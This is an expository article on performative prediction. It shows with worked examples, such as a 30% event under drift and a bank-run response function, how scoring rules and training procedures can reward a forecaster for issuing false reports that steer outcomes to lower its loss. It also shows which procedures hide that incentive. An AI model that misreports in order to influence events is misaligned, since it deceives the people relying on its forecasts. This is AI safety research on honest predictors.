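# Which training procedures teach a predictor to exploit the effects of its own predictions

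## Predictions that change what they predict, and two targets for training

Some forecasts influence the events they are about. Suppose an AI model estimates the probability that a certain bank will suffer a run, and a newspaper prints the estimate. Depositors who read a high number withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely, while a low number keeps them calm. The sociologist Robert K. Merton, who coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy", used a bank run to explain it. Forecasts can also make themselves less accurate. When a navigation service predicts that a side road will be clear, so many drivers may take the road that it jams. Machine-learning researchers call both kinds of prediction *performative*.

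Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, gave the bank example a formula. Write p for the *report*, the probability that the model outputs, and q for the true probability of a run once the report is out. The *response function* f links the two: q = f(p). For the bank they chose

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

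so that a printed 30% leads to a true probability of 24.6%, and a printed 70% to one of 71.8%. (Whatever else the forecaster is unsure of, such as the state of the bank's books, f has already averaged over.) Exactly three reports come true: 10%, 60% and 90%. Each is a *fixed point* of f, a report that is true once made, f(p) = p. Accuracy gives no reason to prefer one of them, although a depositor would much rather live with the 10% than with the 90%.

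Economists once disputed whether a public forecast could come true. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasts generally could not, because people react to an authoritative forecast and their reaction falsifies it. In 1954 Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon answered that at least one report comes true if f is continuous, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*. For a single probability, the graph of f starts on or above the diagonal at p = 0 and ends on or below it at p = 1, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. A continuous graph must therefore meet the diagonal at some p, and a report of that p comes true.

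A fixed point is no longer guaranteed if f has a jump, which can happen in ordinary settings. For example, a school that gives extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff creates a jump at that cutoff. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) uses a response that equals p + 0.01 for p up to one half and p − 0.01 above it. The true value always differs from the prediction by 0.01, so no single number is a fixed point.

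### Scoring a forecast that changes nothing

To train a forecaster one needs a measure of how well it did. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The *Brier loss*, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, is (p − y)², and lower is better. A report of 0.8 costs 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. The *expected loss* averages over the two outcomes, weighting each by its true probability:

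q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

(Both sides multiply out to p² − 2pq + q.) On the right, (p − q)² is the error part, which is zero only when the report p equals the true probability q. The other term, q(1 − q), is the unpredictability part, the loss that even a perfectly informed forecaster should expect. It peaks at 0.25 when q is 0.5 and falls to 0 as q approaches 0 or 1.

If q is fixed, only the error part depends on the report, so the true probability is the only best report. Statisticians call a score with this property *strictly proper*. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the idea, in 1956. They also show that the split is general. The expected value of any proper score is a divergence, which measures how far the report lies from the truth, plus an entropy,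 which depends only on the truth. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, and it is, up to sign, the cross-entropy loss on which developers train large language models. The argument below therefore does not depend on using the Brier loss, although the specific numbers do.

When q depends on the report p, so that q = f(p), the report affects both parts of the expected loss. A forecaster can then lower its loss either by being more accurate or by bringing about an outcome that is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish *learning*, fitting the data as they currently are, from *steering*, moving the data to where the loss is smaller.

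### Two meanings of "best"

When forecasts are performative, "the report with the lowest expected loss" is ambiguous. Let L(p, q) be the expected loss of a report p when the true probability is q.

A report p* is *performatively stable* if no other report has a lower expected loss on the data that p* brings about. This means that p = p* minimises L(p, f(p*)), where f(p*) is held constant. A report is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest expected loss when its effect on the outcome is counted. It minimises L(p, f(p)), where changing p changes both arguments.

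Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under a strictly proper score, a report is performatively stable exactly when it is a fixed point. If the true probability stays at f(p*), the unique best report is f(p*), so a stable p* must equal it. Conversely, if p* = f(p*), then p* is the true probability for the data it produced, and no other report has a better expected score. They use fixed points as their standard of honesty because a reader who acts on a report needs it to remain accurate after publication, which performative optimality does not guarantee.

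Both definitions go back to *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020). *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) dates the field from that paper. The 2020 framework covers predictive models in general. It uses a model with parameters θ instead of a single report, and a *distribution map* D(θ) instead of f. D(θ) is the distribution of data that results when the model is used. The loss need not be a proper score, and the model may be too simple to fit every case. In one of the motivating examples, a bank charges high interest to applicants with a high predicted risk of default, which raises their risk of default.

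Perdomo and colleagues used a biased coin to show that the two targets differ. A feature x is either +1 or −1, the model predicts ½ + θx as the chance of heads, and the true chance is ½ + μx + εθx, where ε measures how strongly the prediction affects the true chance. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). When μ and ε are both 0.2 and x = +1, the stable model predicts 0.75, which is correct. The optimal model predicts 0.83, but the true chance is then 0.77.

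Oesterheld and colleagues narrowed this framework to probability reports under proper scores. The 2020 paper is about how to make a given loss small, whereas Oesterheld and colleagues looked for scores and training schemes under which a forecaster reports what is true. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already studied a similar question for two particular response functions, one of which gives the simplest worked example.

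### One event, two answers

Take an event with a 30% chance of happening, and suppose that a published forecast pulls the true probability a quarter of the way from 0.30 towards the printed number. Then

f(p) = 0.30 + 0.25(p − 0.30) = 0.225 + 0.25p.

Chan calls this kind of response "drift", and Oesterheld and colleagues used the same family in their simulations of yes-or-no forecasts. Solving p = 0.225 + 0.25p gives a single fixed point, 0.30. A forecaster that reports 0.30 is exactly right and has an expected loss of 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21.

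A lower expected loss is possible. Substituting f(p) for q gives an expected loss of 0.5p² − 0.2p + 0.225, which is lowest at p = 0.20, where it equals 0.205. Reporting 0.20 makes the true probability 0.275, so the report is 7.5 percentage points too low.

| Report p | True probability q | Error (p − q)² | Unpredictability q(1 − q) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.250 | 0.0225 | 0.1875 | 0.2100 |
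| 0.20 | 0.275 | 0.0056 | 0.1994 | 0.2050 |
| 0.30 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.2100 | 0.2100 |
| 0.40 | 0.325 | 0.0056 | 0.2194 | 0.2250 |

Lowering the report from 0.30 to 0.20 adds 0.0056 of error. It also makes the event rarer and so less uncertain, which reduces the unpredictability part by 0.0106. The false report therefore scores better by 0.005. Even a report of 0.10, which understates the danger by fifteen percentage points, scores exactly as well as the true one.

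A forecaster that settles on 0.20 is *exploiting influence*, meaning that it chooses a report partly because the report changes the outcome in a way that lowers the loss. With the Brier loss, some small misreport lowers the expected loss at any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, unless f is flat there or the fixed point is exactly one half. This is because, close to a fixed point, error grows with the square of the misreport, while unpredictability changes roughly in proportion to it. For example, moving the report from 0.30 to 0.29 adds about 0.00006 of error but reduces unpredictability by about 0.001, some eighteen times as much.

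Switching to another strictly proper score does not fix this. For drift, Chan proves that under every such score, the original probability is not even a locally optimal report, for any original probability other than 0, 1/2 and 1. Oesterheld and colleagues have two more general results. First, for any strictly proper score and any point strictly between 0 and 1, there is a response function that has that point as its only fixed point but under which some false report scores better. Second, if the response function f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the probability that an optimal report in the interior is also a fixed point is zero. The two targets therefore coincide only in special cases, although the choice of score affects how far apart they are.

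Whether the optimal report is too high or too low depends on the event and on how it responds to the prediction. If the event had started at 70%, the same pull would make 0.80 the best report, since raising the probability would then bring the outcome closer to certainty. If publication instead pushed the 30% event away from the printed number with the same strength, so that f(p) = 0.375 − 0.25p, the best report would be about 0.33, which overstates the danger and so makes the event rarer.

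The gap in loss is small in the drift example, but it can be far larger. Under the response with a jump at one half, Perdomo finds that a calibrated forecaster that mixes between reports at and just above one half has a loss of about 0.25, while a constant report of 0 or 1 would have a loss of 0.01.

The outcome that is easiest to predict is sometimes one that nobody wants. Drift at 30% happens to reward a report that makes the event less likely, which would be welcome if the event were a bank run. But under the bank's response function, the honest reports of 10% and 90% have the same expected Brier loss, 0.09, because a 90% chance of a run is as predictable as a 10% chance. The performatively optimal report is 100%, which raises the true probability of a run to 94.6% and has an expected loss of 0.054, the lowest of any report.

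Records of past outcomes do not show which report is optimal. In the drift example, if someone publishes 0.30 every day, the event happens on 30% of days, and no other constant report would have scored better on those records. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that the data one model brings about are enough to check whether it is stable, but checking whether it is optimal requires knowing what data every other model would have brought about. If someone publishes 0.20 instead, the event happens on 27.5% of days, and on those records a report of 0.275 looks better, with a loss of 0.1994 against 0.2050. But publishing 0.275 raises the true probability to about 0.294 and the expected loss to 0.2078, which is higher than the loss from publishing 0.20.

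A model in training has no access to f as a whole. Losses, gradients or rewards determine how it changes. Which training procedures end at 0.30, and which at 0.20?

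## What decides whether training rewards influence

Gradient descent, the method behind most modern machine learning, changes a model in small steps. At each step the training program computes the *gradient*, the slope of the loss as the model's parameters vary, and moves the parameters downhill. For a forecaster that outputs one number, we can treat the report p as the only parameter. A positive slope at p lowers the next report slightly, a negative slope raises it slightly, and training settles where the slope is zero. Whether the forecaster in the drift example ends at 0.30 or 0.20 therefore depends on which slope the program computes.

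### Accuracy and influence in the gradient

A report p affects its expected loss L(p, f(p)) both directly and through the true probability f(p). The chain rule of calculus gives each effect its own term:

slope of L(p, f(p)) = ∂L/∂p + f′(p) × ∂L/∂q.

The *accuracy term*, ∂L/∂p, holds the true probability q fixed. The *influence term* multiplies f′(p), the rate at which the true probability follows the report, by ∂L/∂q, the rate at which the loss rises as the event becomes likelier. With the Brier loss, ∂L/∂p is 2(p − q). The other derivative, ∂L/∂q, is 1 − 2p, which is the loss if the event happens, (1 − p)², minus the loss if it does not, p². In the drift example, where f(p) = 0.225 + 0.25p, the terms are

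- accuracy: 2(p − f(p)) = 1.5p − 0.45
- influence: 0.25(1 − 2p) = 0.25 − 0.5p
- sum: p − 0.2.

The accuracy term is zero at a report of 0.30, but the influence term there is 0.10, so descent on their sum lowers the report. Descent stops at 0.20, where an accuracy term of −0.15 cancels an influence term of 0.15.

In *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021) made the same split for models with many parameters. They wrote the loss as a function of two models, one that makes the predictions and one whose use produced the data. They then took the gradient with respect to each and set the two models equal.

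The accounting also works for a large change. Suppose a forecaster switches from 0.30 to 0.20. If the true probability stayed at 0.30, the new report would have an expected loss of 0.220, which is 0.010 more than the old one. But the switch lowers the true probability to 0.275, which reduces the loss by 0.015, to 0.205. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the first amount learning and the second steering, a distinction that goes back to *Performative Power* (2022). Steering includes both the fall in unpredictability and the gain from the true probability moving closer to the report of 0.20.

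Other strictly proper scores behave the same way. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the accuracy term is proportional to the gap between p and f(p), so for the usual scores it is zero only at fixed points. With the logarithmic score, the accuracy term in the drift example is again zero at 0.30, and the sum is zero at about 0.23.

### Why sampled outcomes drop the influence term

A training program never observes the true probability. It observes an outcome y and computes the slope of the Brier loss (p − y)², which is 2(p − y). Suppose the forecaster reports 0.20, so that the event happens with probability 0.275. If the event happens, the slope is −1.6 and the next report is higher. If it does not, the slope is 0.4 and the next report is lower. The average slope is

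0.275 × (−1.6) + 0.725 × 0.4 = −0.15.

This is the accuracy term at 0.20, without the influence term. Over many rounds the report rises to 0.30, where the upward and downward steps cancel on average.

The influence term is missing because the calculation treats y as a fixed number. The report p affects the chance that y is 1, but differentiating (p − y)² with y fixed leaves that effect out. The expected loss, f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p², includes it because f(p) sets the weights on the two outcomes. Differentiating those weights gives the influence term, f′(p) × ((1 − p)² − p²). The average slope of (p − y)² over outcomes therefore differs from the slope of the expected loss by this term.

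Programmers sometimes use a *stop-gradient*, written ⊥, to treat a quantity as a constant. It leaves the value unchanged but sets its derivative to zero. TensorFlow provides it as stop_gradient and PyTorch as detach. An ordinary function that returns its input unchanged has a slope of 1, so Oesterheld and colleagues treat ⊥ as a notational convention. Two of them, Treutlein and Hudson, had already used it in a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, to describe training on sampled outcomes. On average, such training follows the gradient of L(p, ⊥f(p)), which treats the true probability f(p) as a constant.

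The stop-gradient changes the slope of the loss but not its value. L(p, ⊥f(p)) equals L(p, f(p)) at every report, and both are 0.205 at 0.20 and 0.210 at 0.30. A forecaster that starts at 0.20 and trains on sampled outcomes therefore becomes more accurate while its average loss rises. An engineer who responded to the rise by going back to the version with the lowest loss would restore the false report of 0.20.

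### Response and credit

Training rewards influence only if the outcomes used in training depend on the model's reports and the update credits each report with the outcome it caused.

The response condition fails when a model trains on recorded outcomes. Older forecasts may have affected those outcomes, but the new model's predictions cannot change them. During training, f is therefore constant and the influence term is zero, so even a method that differentiates the full expected loss has no influence to exploit. The classical theory of scoring rules took this lack of influence for granted. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that John McCarthy's 1956 paper explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the forecaster's client could influence the event.

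Training rewards influence only if the predictions can change the outcomes used in training. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) separates a prediction's effect on the sample from its effect on the population. An app's predictions might change the behaviour of its existing users (the sample), of everyone who could use it (the population), or of both. A forecaster trained entirely on archived data could influence a whole population after its release, but that influence would not have lowered its training loss.

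The credit condition is easier to miss. One way to meet it is to follow a gradient that runs through f, which requires some estimate of how outcomes respond. Another is to try several reports, let each have its own outcomes, and keep the one that does best. The second way needs no knowledge of f at all, but it does depend on keeping the outcomes apart, as a comparison of 0.20 and 0.30 in the drift example makes clear:

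| Outcomes used for scoring | Expected loss of 0.20 | Expected loss of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Days with 0.30 in print | 0.220 | 0.210 |
| Days with 0.20 in print | 0.205 | 0.200 |
| Each report on its own days | 0.205 | 0.210 |

If both reports are scored on the same days, 0.30 gets the better score, regardless of which report was published. The false report scores better only in the last row, where each report is scored on the outcomes it helped to produce.

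The same choice appears in the theory of *regret*, which measures how much worse a forecaster did than the best alternative. Oesterheld and colleagues score the alternatives on the outcomes that followed the forecaster's actual reports. They prove that, under mild conditions, average regret then shrinks to zero exactly when average prediction error does. Meena Jagadeesan and colleagues had instead scored each alternative on the outcomes it would have caused. Under that definition, low regret requires performatively optimal predictions.

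Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, normally meets the credit condition, because each sampled report receives the reward that follows it. Treutlein and Hudson point to an exception, *decoupled approval*, which independently draws the action to be carried out and the action to be judged. In the drift example, this method would publish one randomly drawn report and score another drawn separately. Every candidate would then be scored against the same mixture of outcomes, as in the first two rows of the table, and training would again favour 0.30.

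Choosing which version of a model to release can also reward influence. Engineers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training and choose one to release. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) warn that choosing checkpoints by their errors after deployment would create pressure to steer the world, even if each checkpoint came from ordinary supervised training. They therefore require that the objective, update rule and checkpoint-selection rule for their proposed forecaster, the core of a design called Scientist AI, all ignore the effects of its answers. Treutlein and Hudson raise a similar concern about automated searches that pick the training settings with the best score on live outcomes.

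A model trained this way can still learn how its predictions influence events. Bengio and colleagues want their forecaster to answer questions such as "how likely is this event if the system publishes 0.20?", which amounts to learning f. Their design lets no training signal flow back through the published prediction, so the forecaster gets no extra reward for knowing f. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the aim similarly, as a model that can forecast how an action would change the world but does not improve its training objective by causing that change. A model can therefore know that publishing 0.20 would lower its loss, even though its training did not favour that report for that reason.

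### Influence on the event and influence on later data

In the drift example, a report influences the event it is about. A model can also influence the data it later receives. For example, a recommender system that predicts readers' clicks might drive away readers whose tastes are hard to predict. This would not make its current predictions more accurate, but its later predictions would be easier because the remaining readers are more predictable.

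*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) isolates this second kind of influence in a very small prediction task. At each step the model predicts two random numbers, both with an average of zero, and its loss is the squared error. The best prediction for the current step is always zero for both numbers. However, if the model predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other has no randomness at the next step. The number it mispredicts has a variance of 1, so predicting just over 0.5 raises the expected squared error on that number from 1 to about 1.25, but lowers the next step's expected loss by the other number's entire variance. This reduces total loss over time if that variance is greater than 0.25.

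Even the full gradient of the current step's expected loss does not reward this sacrifice, because the current outcomes do not respond to the prediction and the benefit appears only in a later loss. An update can reward influence on later data only if it credits a prediction with losses that come after it. Reinforcement learning does this if it adds up rewards over several steps. If it counts only the immediate reward, it can favour a report that shifts the predicted event, but it gives no credit for better data at later steps. Selection by performance can also reward influence on later data if performance is measured after the effect has occurred.

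The two kinds of influence are hard to distinguish when people react slowly. In a second 2021 paper, *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*, Izzo, Ying and Zou consider populations whose data depend on both the current model and the population's previous state. A loss measured right after deployment then captures only part of the model's effect, and the rest appears in later data.

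A model's influence can also outlast the model. Bengio and colleagues allow the observed consequences of one model's answers to enter the dataset for a later training run. Those answers may make the data easier for the next model to fit, but the first model was trained on a fixed dataset, so its training did not reward it for this. Repeated retraining has much the same structure. In Kehrenberg and colleagues' description of performative prediction, developers optimise a model, the data shift when they deploy it, and the cycle repeats. Because the shift happens between fits, the data stay fixed during each fit.

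### Incentives that training hides

In Krueger and colleagues' terms, an incentive for some behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve the model's measured performance, and *absent* otherwise. A present incentive is *revealed* if the learning algorithm would come to produce the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* otherwise. A model *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way.

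Suppose some of the recommender's readers are easier to predict than others. If it trains on a fixed log of old clicks, the incentive to drive away the less predictable readers is absent, because its recommendations can't change who is in the log. On a live site the incentive is present, but it can still be hidden if each update uses only the latest click and ignores who comes back. Adding population-based training, which trains several models side by side and periodically replaces the worst performers with copies of the best, reveals the incentive, because models that have lost their least predictable readers will tend to perform better and be copied. The recommender pursues the incentive if it does drive such readers away. It might not, for instance because it is too hard to learn which articles have that effect, or because changing readers' interests improves its performance more.

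For the forecaster in the drift example, the response condition largely determines whether the incentive is present, and the credit condition determines whether it is revealed. A response creates an incentive only if moving the outcome lowers the loss. If the event had started at exactly 50%, outcomes would respond to reports just as strongly, but no misreport would lower the expected Brier loss.

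A revealed incentive can also be too weak to matter in practice. In the drift example, publishing 0.20 has an advantage of only 0.005 over publishing 0.30, while the loss varies a great deal from day to day. Each report would have to be published for about 17,000 days before the expected gap reached twice its standard error. A month-long search comparing the two would choose almost at random, so a forecaster that stayed at 0.30 afterwards would be poor evidence that the incentive was hidden. Krueger and colleagues designed their tasks to be extremely simple because a model in a complicated setting might fail to pursue an incentive due to limited capacity, too little training or chance.

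Hiding an incentive does not prevent the behaviour, as Krueger and colleagues also stress. A forecaster with no reward for influence may still publish a 90% chance of a bank run and help cause the run. Some influence is welcome. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a collision warning that makes a driver brake and so prevents the collision it predicted.

The table below applies the two conditions to influence on the predicted event. The last column gives the report each procedure favours in the drift example, assuming it runs long enough to settle and its estimates are good. For influence on later data, the credit condition also requires the procedure to count later losses.

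| Training procedure | Do training outcomes respond to the model's reports? | Does the update credit a report with its own outcome? | Report favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on recorded outcomes | No | No | The frequency in the records |
| Repeated retraining | Yes, between rounds | No, each round takes its data as fixed | 0.30 |
| Gradient steps on live sampled outcomes | Yes | No, the outcome counts as a constant | 0.30 |
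| Performative gradient | Yes | Yes, through an estimate of how outcomes respond | 0.20 |
| Derivative-free search on live outcomes | Yes | Yes, if each candidate has its own outcomes | 0.20 |
| Population-based training on live outcomes | Yes | Only when it copies the better models | Between 0.20 and 0.30, depending on the strength of selection |
| Policy gradient on live outcomes | Yes | Yes, through the reward for each sampled report | 0.20 |
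| Policy gradient on recorded outcomes | No | Yes, but the outcome is the same for every report | The frequency in the records |

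## Repeated supervised retraining

A company that runs a forecasting model usually retrains it. Each round fits a new model to the outcomes that occurred while the previous one was in use. No single round rewards the model for influencing outcomes, but the predictions still change from round to round because each model's predictions affect the outcomes used to train the next. Where the predictions end up depends on the response function, how far each round moves the model, and where training starts.

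### Refitting from scratch

Perdomo and colleagues call the simplest version *repeated risk minimisation*. In each round, the trainer finds the model with the lowest expected loss on the data that resulted from deploying the previous model. For a single event and a strictly proper score, the best report on those data is the event's probability when the previous report is published. If the last report was p, the next is therefore f(p).

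In the drift example, where f(p) = 0.225 + 0.25p, a forecaster that starts at 0.90 goes through

0.90 → 0.45 → 0.3375 → 0.309 → 0.302 → …

While the published prediction is 0.90, the event happens on 45% of days, so the next model predicts 0.45. That lower prediction reduces the true probability to 33.75%. The slope of f is 0.25, so each refit leaves a quarter of the previous distance to 0.30. Any strictly proper score would give the same sequence, because the best report under all of them is the true probability.

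Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this for models with many parameters. They need three conditions:

- *Strong convexity.* As the parameters vary, the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ. Its minimum is then sharp enough that a small change in the data moves the best model only a little.
- *Smoothness.* The slope of the loss changes at a rate of at most β when the parameters or the data change.
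- *Limited sensitivity.* When the parameters change by some amount, the data distribution moves by at most ε times that amount. The measure of movement is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other.

If ε is less than γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and each refit multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ. For one report under the Brier loss, γ and β are both 2 and ε is the largest absolute slope of f, so the condition requires that slope to be below 1. Under similar conditions, the stable model's loss is also close to the lowest achievable.

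Refitting can fail if any one of these conditions is missing. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the loss is not strongly convex and refitting can cycle for ever, even when the data barely respond to the model. The loss is the outcome times the parameter θ, which must lie between −1 and 1, and the outcome is a small positive multiple of the previous θ. The only stable choice is 0. But a linear loss with any slope, however slight, has its minimum at one end of the range, so a positive θ leads to −1, which leads to 1, and so on.

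Sometimes no stable model exists, so retraining cannot converge. In another of their examples, an event is certain if the report is below one half and impossible otherwise. A report of 0 makes the event happen, so the next report is 1, which prevents the event and returns the report to 0. Every forecast is as wrong as possible. A finite ε rules out such jumps in the event's probability. If ε is finite, the loss is convex and continuous, and the parameters are bounded, a stable model does exist, but refitting may not find it.

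Real refits also use finite samples. With 1,000 days of outcomes per round, sampling error moves each new report in the drift example by about 1.5 percentage points, so the reports would hover around 0.30 without settling on it.

### Taking smaller steps

A trainer can also move the model only part of the way towards the latest data. In *repeated gradient descent*, each round takes one gradient step on the current data and then publishes the result. With the Brier loss, the step is

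next p = p + s(f(p) − p),

where s is twice the learning rate. The report moves a fraction s of the way to the true probability, and s = 1 is a full refit. Near a fixed point, a step multiplies the distance to it by 1 − s(1 − f′), where f′ is the slope of f there. Full refitting multiplies the distance by f′ itself, so it converges only if f′ lies between −1 and 1. A small step shrinks the distance whenever f′ is below 1, including when it is a large negative number. Treutlein and Hudson prove this for strictly proper scores in general, under mild smoothness conditions, for starting points close enough to the fixed point.

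A self-defeating forecast shows the difference. Suppose that drivers avoid a road when a navigation service predicts a jam, and that the true probability of a jam is 0.9 − 2p for reports up to 0.45 and zero above that. The slope is −2 and the fixed point is 0.30. Full refitting from 0.31 overshoots by more each time:

0.31 → 0.28 → 0.34 → 0.22 → 0.46 → 0 → 0.90 → 0 → 0.90 → …

The service ends up alternating between a forecast of no jam, which fills the road, and a forecast of a near-certain jam, which empties it. With s = 0.2, each step instead multiplies the distance to the fixed point of 0.30 by 0.4, so the reports go 0.31, 0.304, 0.3016 and so on toward 0.30. Reports that start near the fixed point converge to it for any s below two thirds.

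If f′ is above 1, the report moves away from the fixed point whatever the step size. This explains an apparent conflict with *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020), which proves that γ/β is a sharp threshold for repeated gradient descent too. The paper's measure of sensitivity ignores the direction of the response, so a guarantee based on it has to cover the worst case. In the paper's counterexample, a higher parameter produces higher outcomes, and retraining on those outcomes raises the parameter further. If the response is equally strong but self-defeating, a higher parameter produces lower outcomes, and gradient descent can still converge with small steps.

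### Learning from one outcome at a time

Online stochastic gradient descent takes a step after each observed outcome, without first measuring the true probability. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues distinguish two schedules for publishing the updated model. Under *greedy deployment*, the trainer publishes it after every outcome. Under *lazy deployment*, the trainer takes many steps on outcomes from the same published model before replacing it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the lazy schedule as an approximation to full refitting that improves as the trainer takes more steps between deployments.

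Both schedules converge to the stable model if ε is below γ/β. With greedy deployment and step sizes that shrink suitably, the average squared distance to the stable model falls in proportion to 1/k after k steps, the usual rate for data that do not respond to the model. Lazy deployment can reach the same accuracy with far fewer releases but needs more data, which is worthwhile if releases are expensive or if people find it hard to adapt to each new model.

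In simulations, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that greedy deployment was faster when the data responded weakly to predictions and lazy deployment was faster when they responded strongly. One simulation used credit records for 18,357 people, who could adjust three of their ten recorded features to look like safer borrowers. Convergence was guaranteed only for sensitivities below about 0.011. Greedy deployment did better at a sensitivity of 0.001. Lazy deployment did much better at 100, about nine thousand times the threshold, and the team could still find a stable model there by refitting until the model stopped changing. The guarantee is based on the worst case, so retraining may still converge above the threshold for a particular population.

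Data also change for reasons unrelated to the forecasts, so the stable model itself changes over time. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the analysis of both schedules to this case. Greedy deployment still tracks the stable model on average if the distance the stable model moves at step t shrinks faster than 1/t.

### Fitting all past outcomes

The procedures so far use only data from the current model, but developers often keep their old data and fit the model to old and new data together. Treutlein and Hudson study this through the *backwards-facing oracle*, a design that Stuart Armstrong discussed in 2018. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions, and a backwards-facing oracle tries to explain past outcomes and then applies the result to the next question. In Treutlein and Hudson's version, each update follows the gradient of the average loss over all outcomes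 so far. They prove that, under mild conditions on the score, if f is continuous and the reports converge to a value strictly between 0 and 1, that value is a fixed point. They do not prove that the reports converge.

For one repeated event, fully fitting a predictor to the whole history under the Brier loss makes it report the average of all past outcomes. The t-th outcome moves that average 1/t of the way towards itself, so this is online gradient descent with a shrinking step. The smaller steps can reduce the swings in the navigation service's reports that occur when each refit uses only the latest data.

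The drawback of refitting on all past outcomes is that the report changes slowly. Suppose the drift forecaster starts with 100 old outcomes, 90 of them positive. Leaving chance aside, its report would need about 25,500 further outcomes to fall to 0.309, whereas refitting on fresh data reaches that level in three rounds. Until then the forecaster overstates the danger, because it gives outcomes that followed its earlier, higher reports the same weight as recent ones.

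Training on a long and varied history can also teach a model patterns that its own predictions created. Suppose that f has two fixed points that attract nearby reports, and that the model's inputs include whether the date is odd or even. If early outcomes happen to differ between odd and even days, the model may learn a high probability for one and a low probability for the other. The public reacts to each day's forecast in a way that makes both probabilities accurate. The date had no effect on the event until the model began to use it, but the records now support the pattern.

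### Neural networks and hard cases

Perdomo and colleagues' conditions exclude most modern models, because a neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters. It usually is convex in the network's predictions, and Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, build on this. They assume that the data respond to the predictions, whatever parameters produced them, and prove that refitting converges to a single set of stable predictions if the response is weak enough. (A later version corrects inaccuracies in the main theorem.)

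In exchange, they need a stricter limit on how the data shift. They measure the shift by the chi-squared divergence, which is infinite if a new model brings about cases that were previously impossible. With the earth mover's distance instead, they construct an example in which refitting alternates between two models forever. The theorem also assumes that every refit finds the best network for its data, which real training can only approximate.

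Refitting is guaranteed to converge when the ratio ρ = εβ/γ is below 1. For stronger responses, with ρ just above 1, *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding even an approximately stable model is *PPAD-complete*. PPAD-complete problems always have a solution, but there is probably no fast general method for finding it, whether by refitting or otherwise. The best-known example is computing a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone.

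The proof starts with any continuous map T whose fixed points are hard to find and makes the data respond to a model x so that the best refit is (1 − λ)x + λT(x), for a small λ. A model is then stable exactly when it is a fixed point of T. Because λ is small, each refit nearly copies the old model, which keeps ρ close to 1. Moving ρ closer to 1 requires a smaller λ, which also raises the required precision. The problem remains hard even for a squared-error loss and data that respond along straight lines.

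Anagnostides and colleagues also show, without relying on any conjecture about PPAD, that a method may need exponentially many rounds in the number of parameters if it learns about the world only by publishing models and seeing the resulting refits. Fast methods do exist very close to the threshold, and they can succeed where plain refitting would be slow or fail. A stronger penalty on large parameters (regularisation) could also bring ρ back below 1, but it changes the problem and may remove the stable models worth having.

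Finding a fixed point is hard when the model has many parameters or the required precision is extreme. It is easy for a single yes-or-no forecast if the event's probability changes continuously with the forecast. A trainer could publish 0.5 for a while and see whether the event happens more or less than half the time, which shows which half of the range must contain a fixed point. Halving the range ten times this way locates a fixed point to within 0.001. This method doesn't work for a model that answers thousands of related questions.

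### Stability on average, and three kinds of regret

Some of these obstacles disappear if the trainer does not require a single stable model. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, consider a trainer who keeps every model from a training run and draws one at random for each prediction. This mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture as a whole brings about. They prove that any *no-regret* algorithm produces a nearly stable mixture. An algorithm has no regret if its average loss approaches that of the best fixed model on the same sequence of data, however that sequence arose. Online gradient descent has no regret when the loss is convex, and so does refitting on all past data when the loss is strongly convex.

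This theorem makes no assumptions about how the population responds to predictions, so the response can be strong, discontinuous or self-defeating. The proof needs little more than the definition of no-regret. A no-regret algorithm must already handle an opponent who picks each round's data after seeing the current model, and a population that reacts to forecasts is no harder to handle than that opponent.

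Retraining on a mixture of all past data reduces the loss for an event that always happens when its forecast probability is below one half and never happens otherwise. A forecaster that starts at 0 and then reports the average of all past outcomes forecasts 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, approaching one half. Its daily loss approaches 0.25, whereas refitting on only the latest data gives a loss of 1 every day.

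However, a stable mixture guarantees less accuracy than a fixed point does. In that example, every late report is close to one half, while the true probability is always 0 or 1. The mixture is stable because the errors cancel in the pooled data, where the event happens about half the time. With single reports under the Brier loss, a mixture is by definition stable if its average squared error is no larger than the variance of the true probability across its reports, so individual forecasts can be badly wrong when that probability varies widely.

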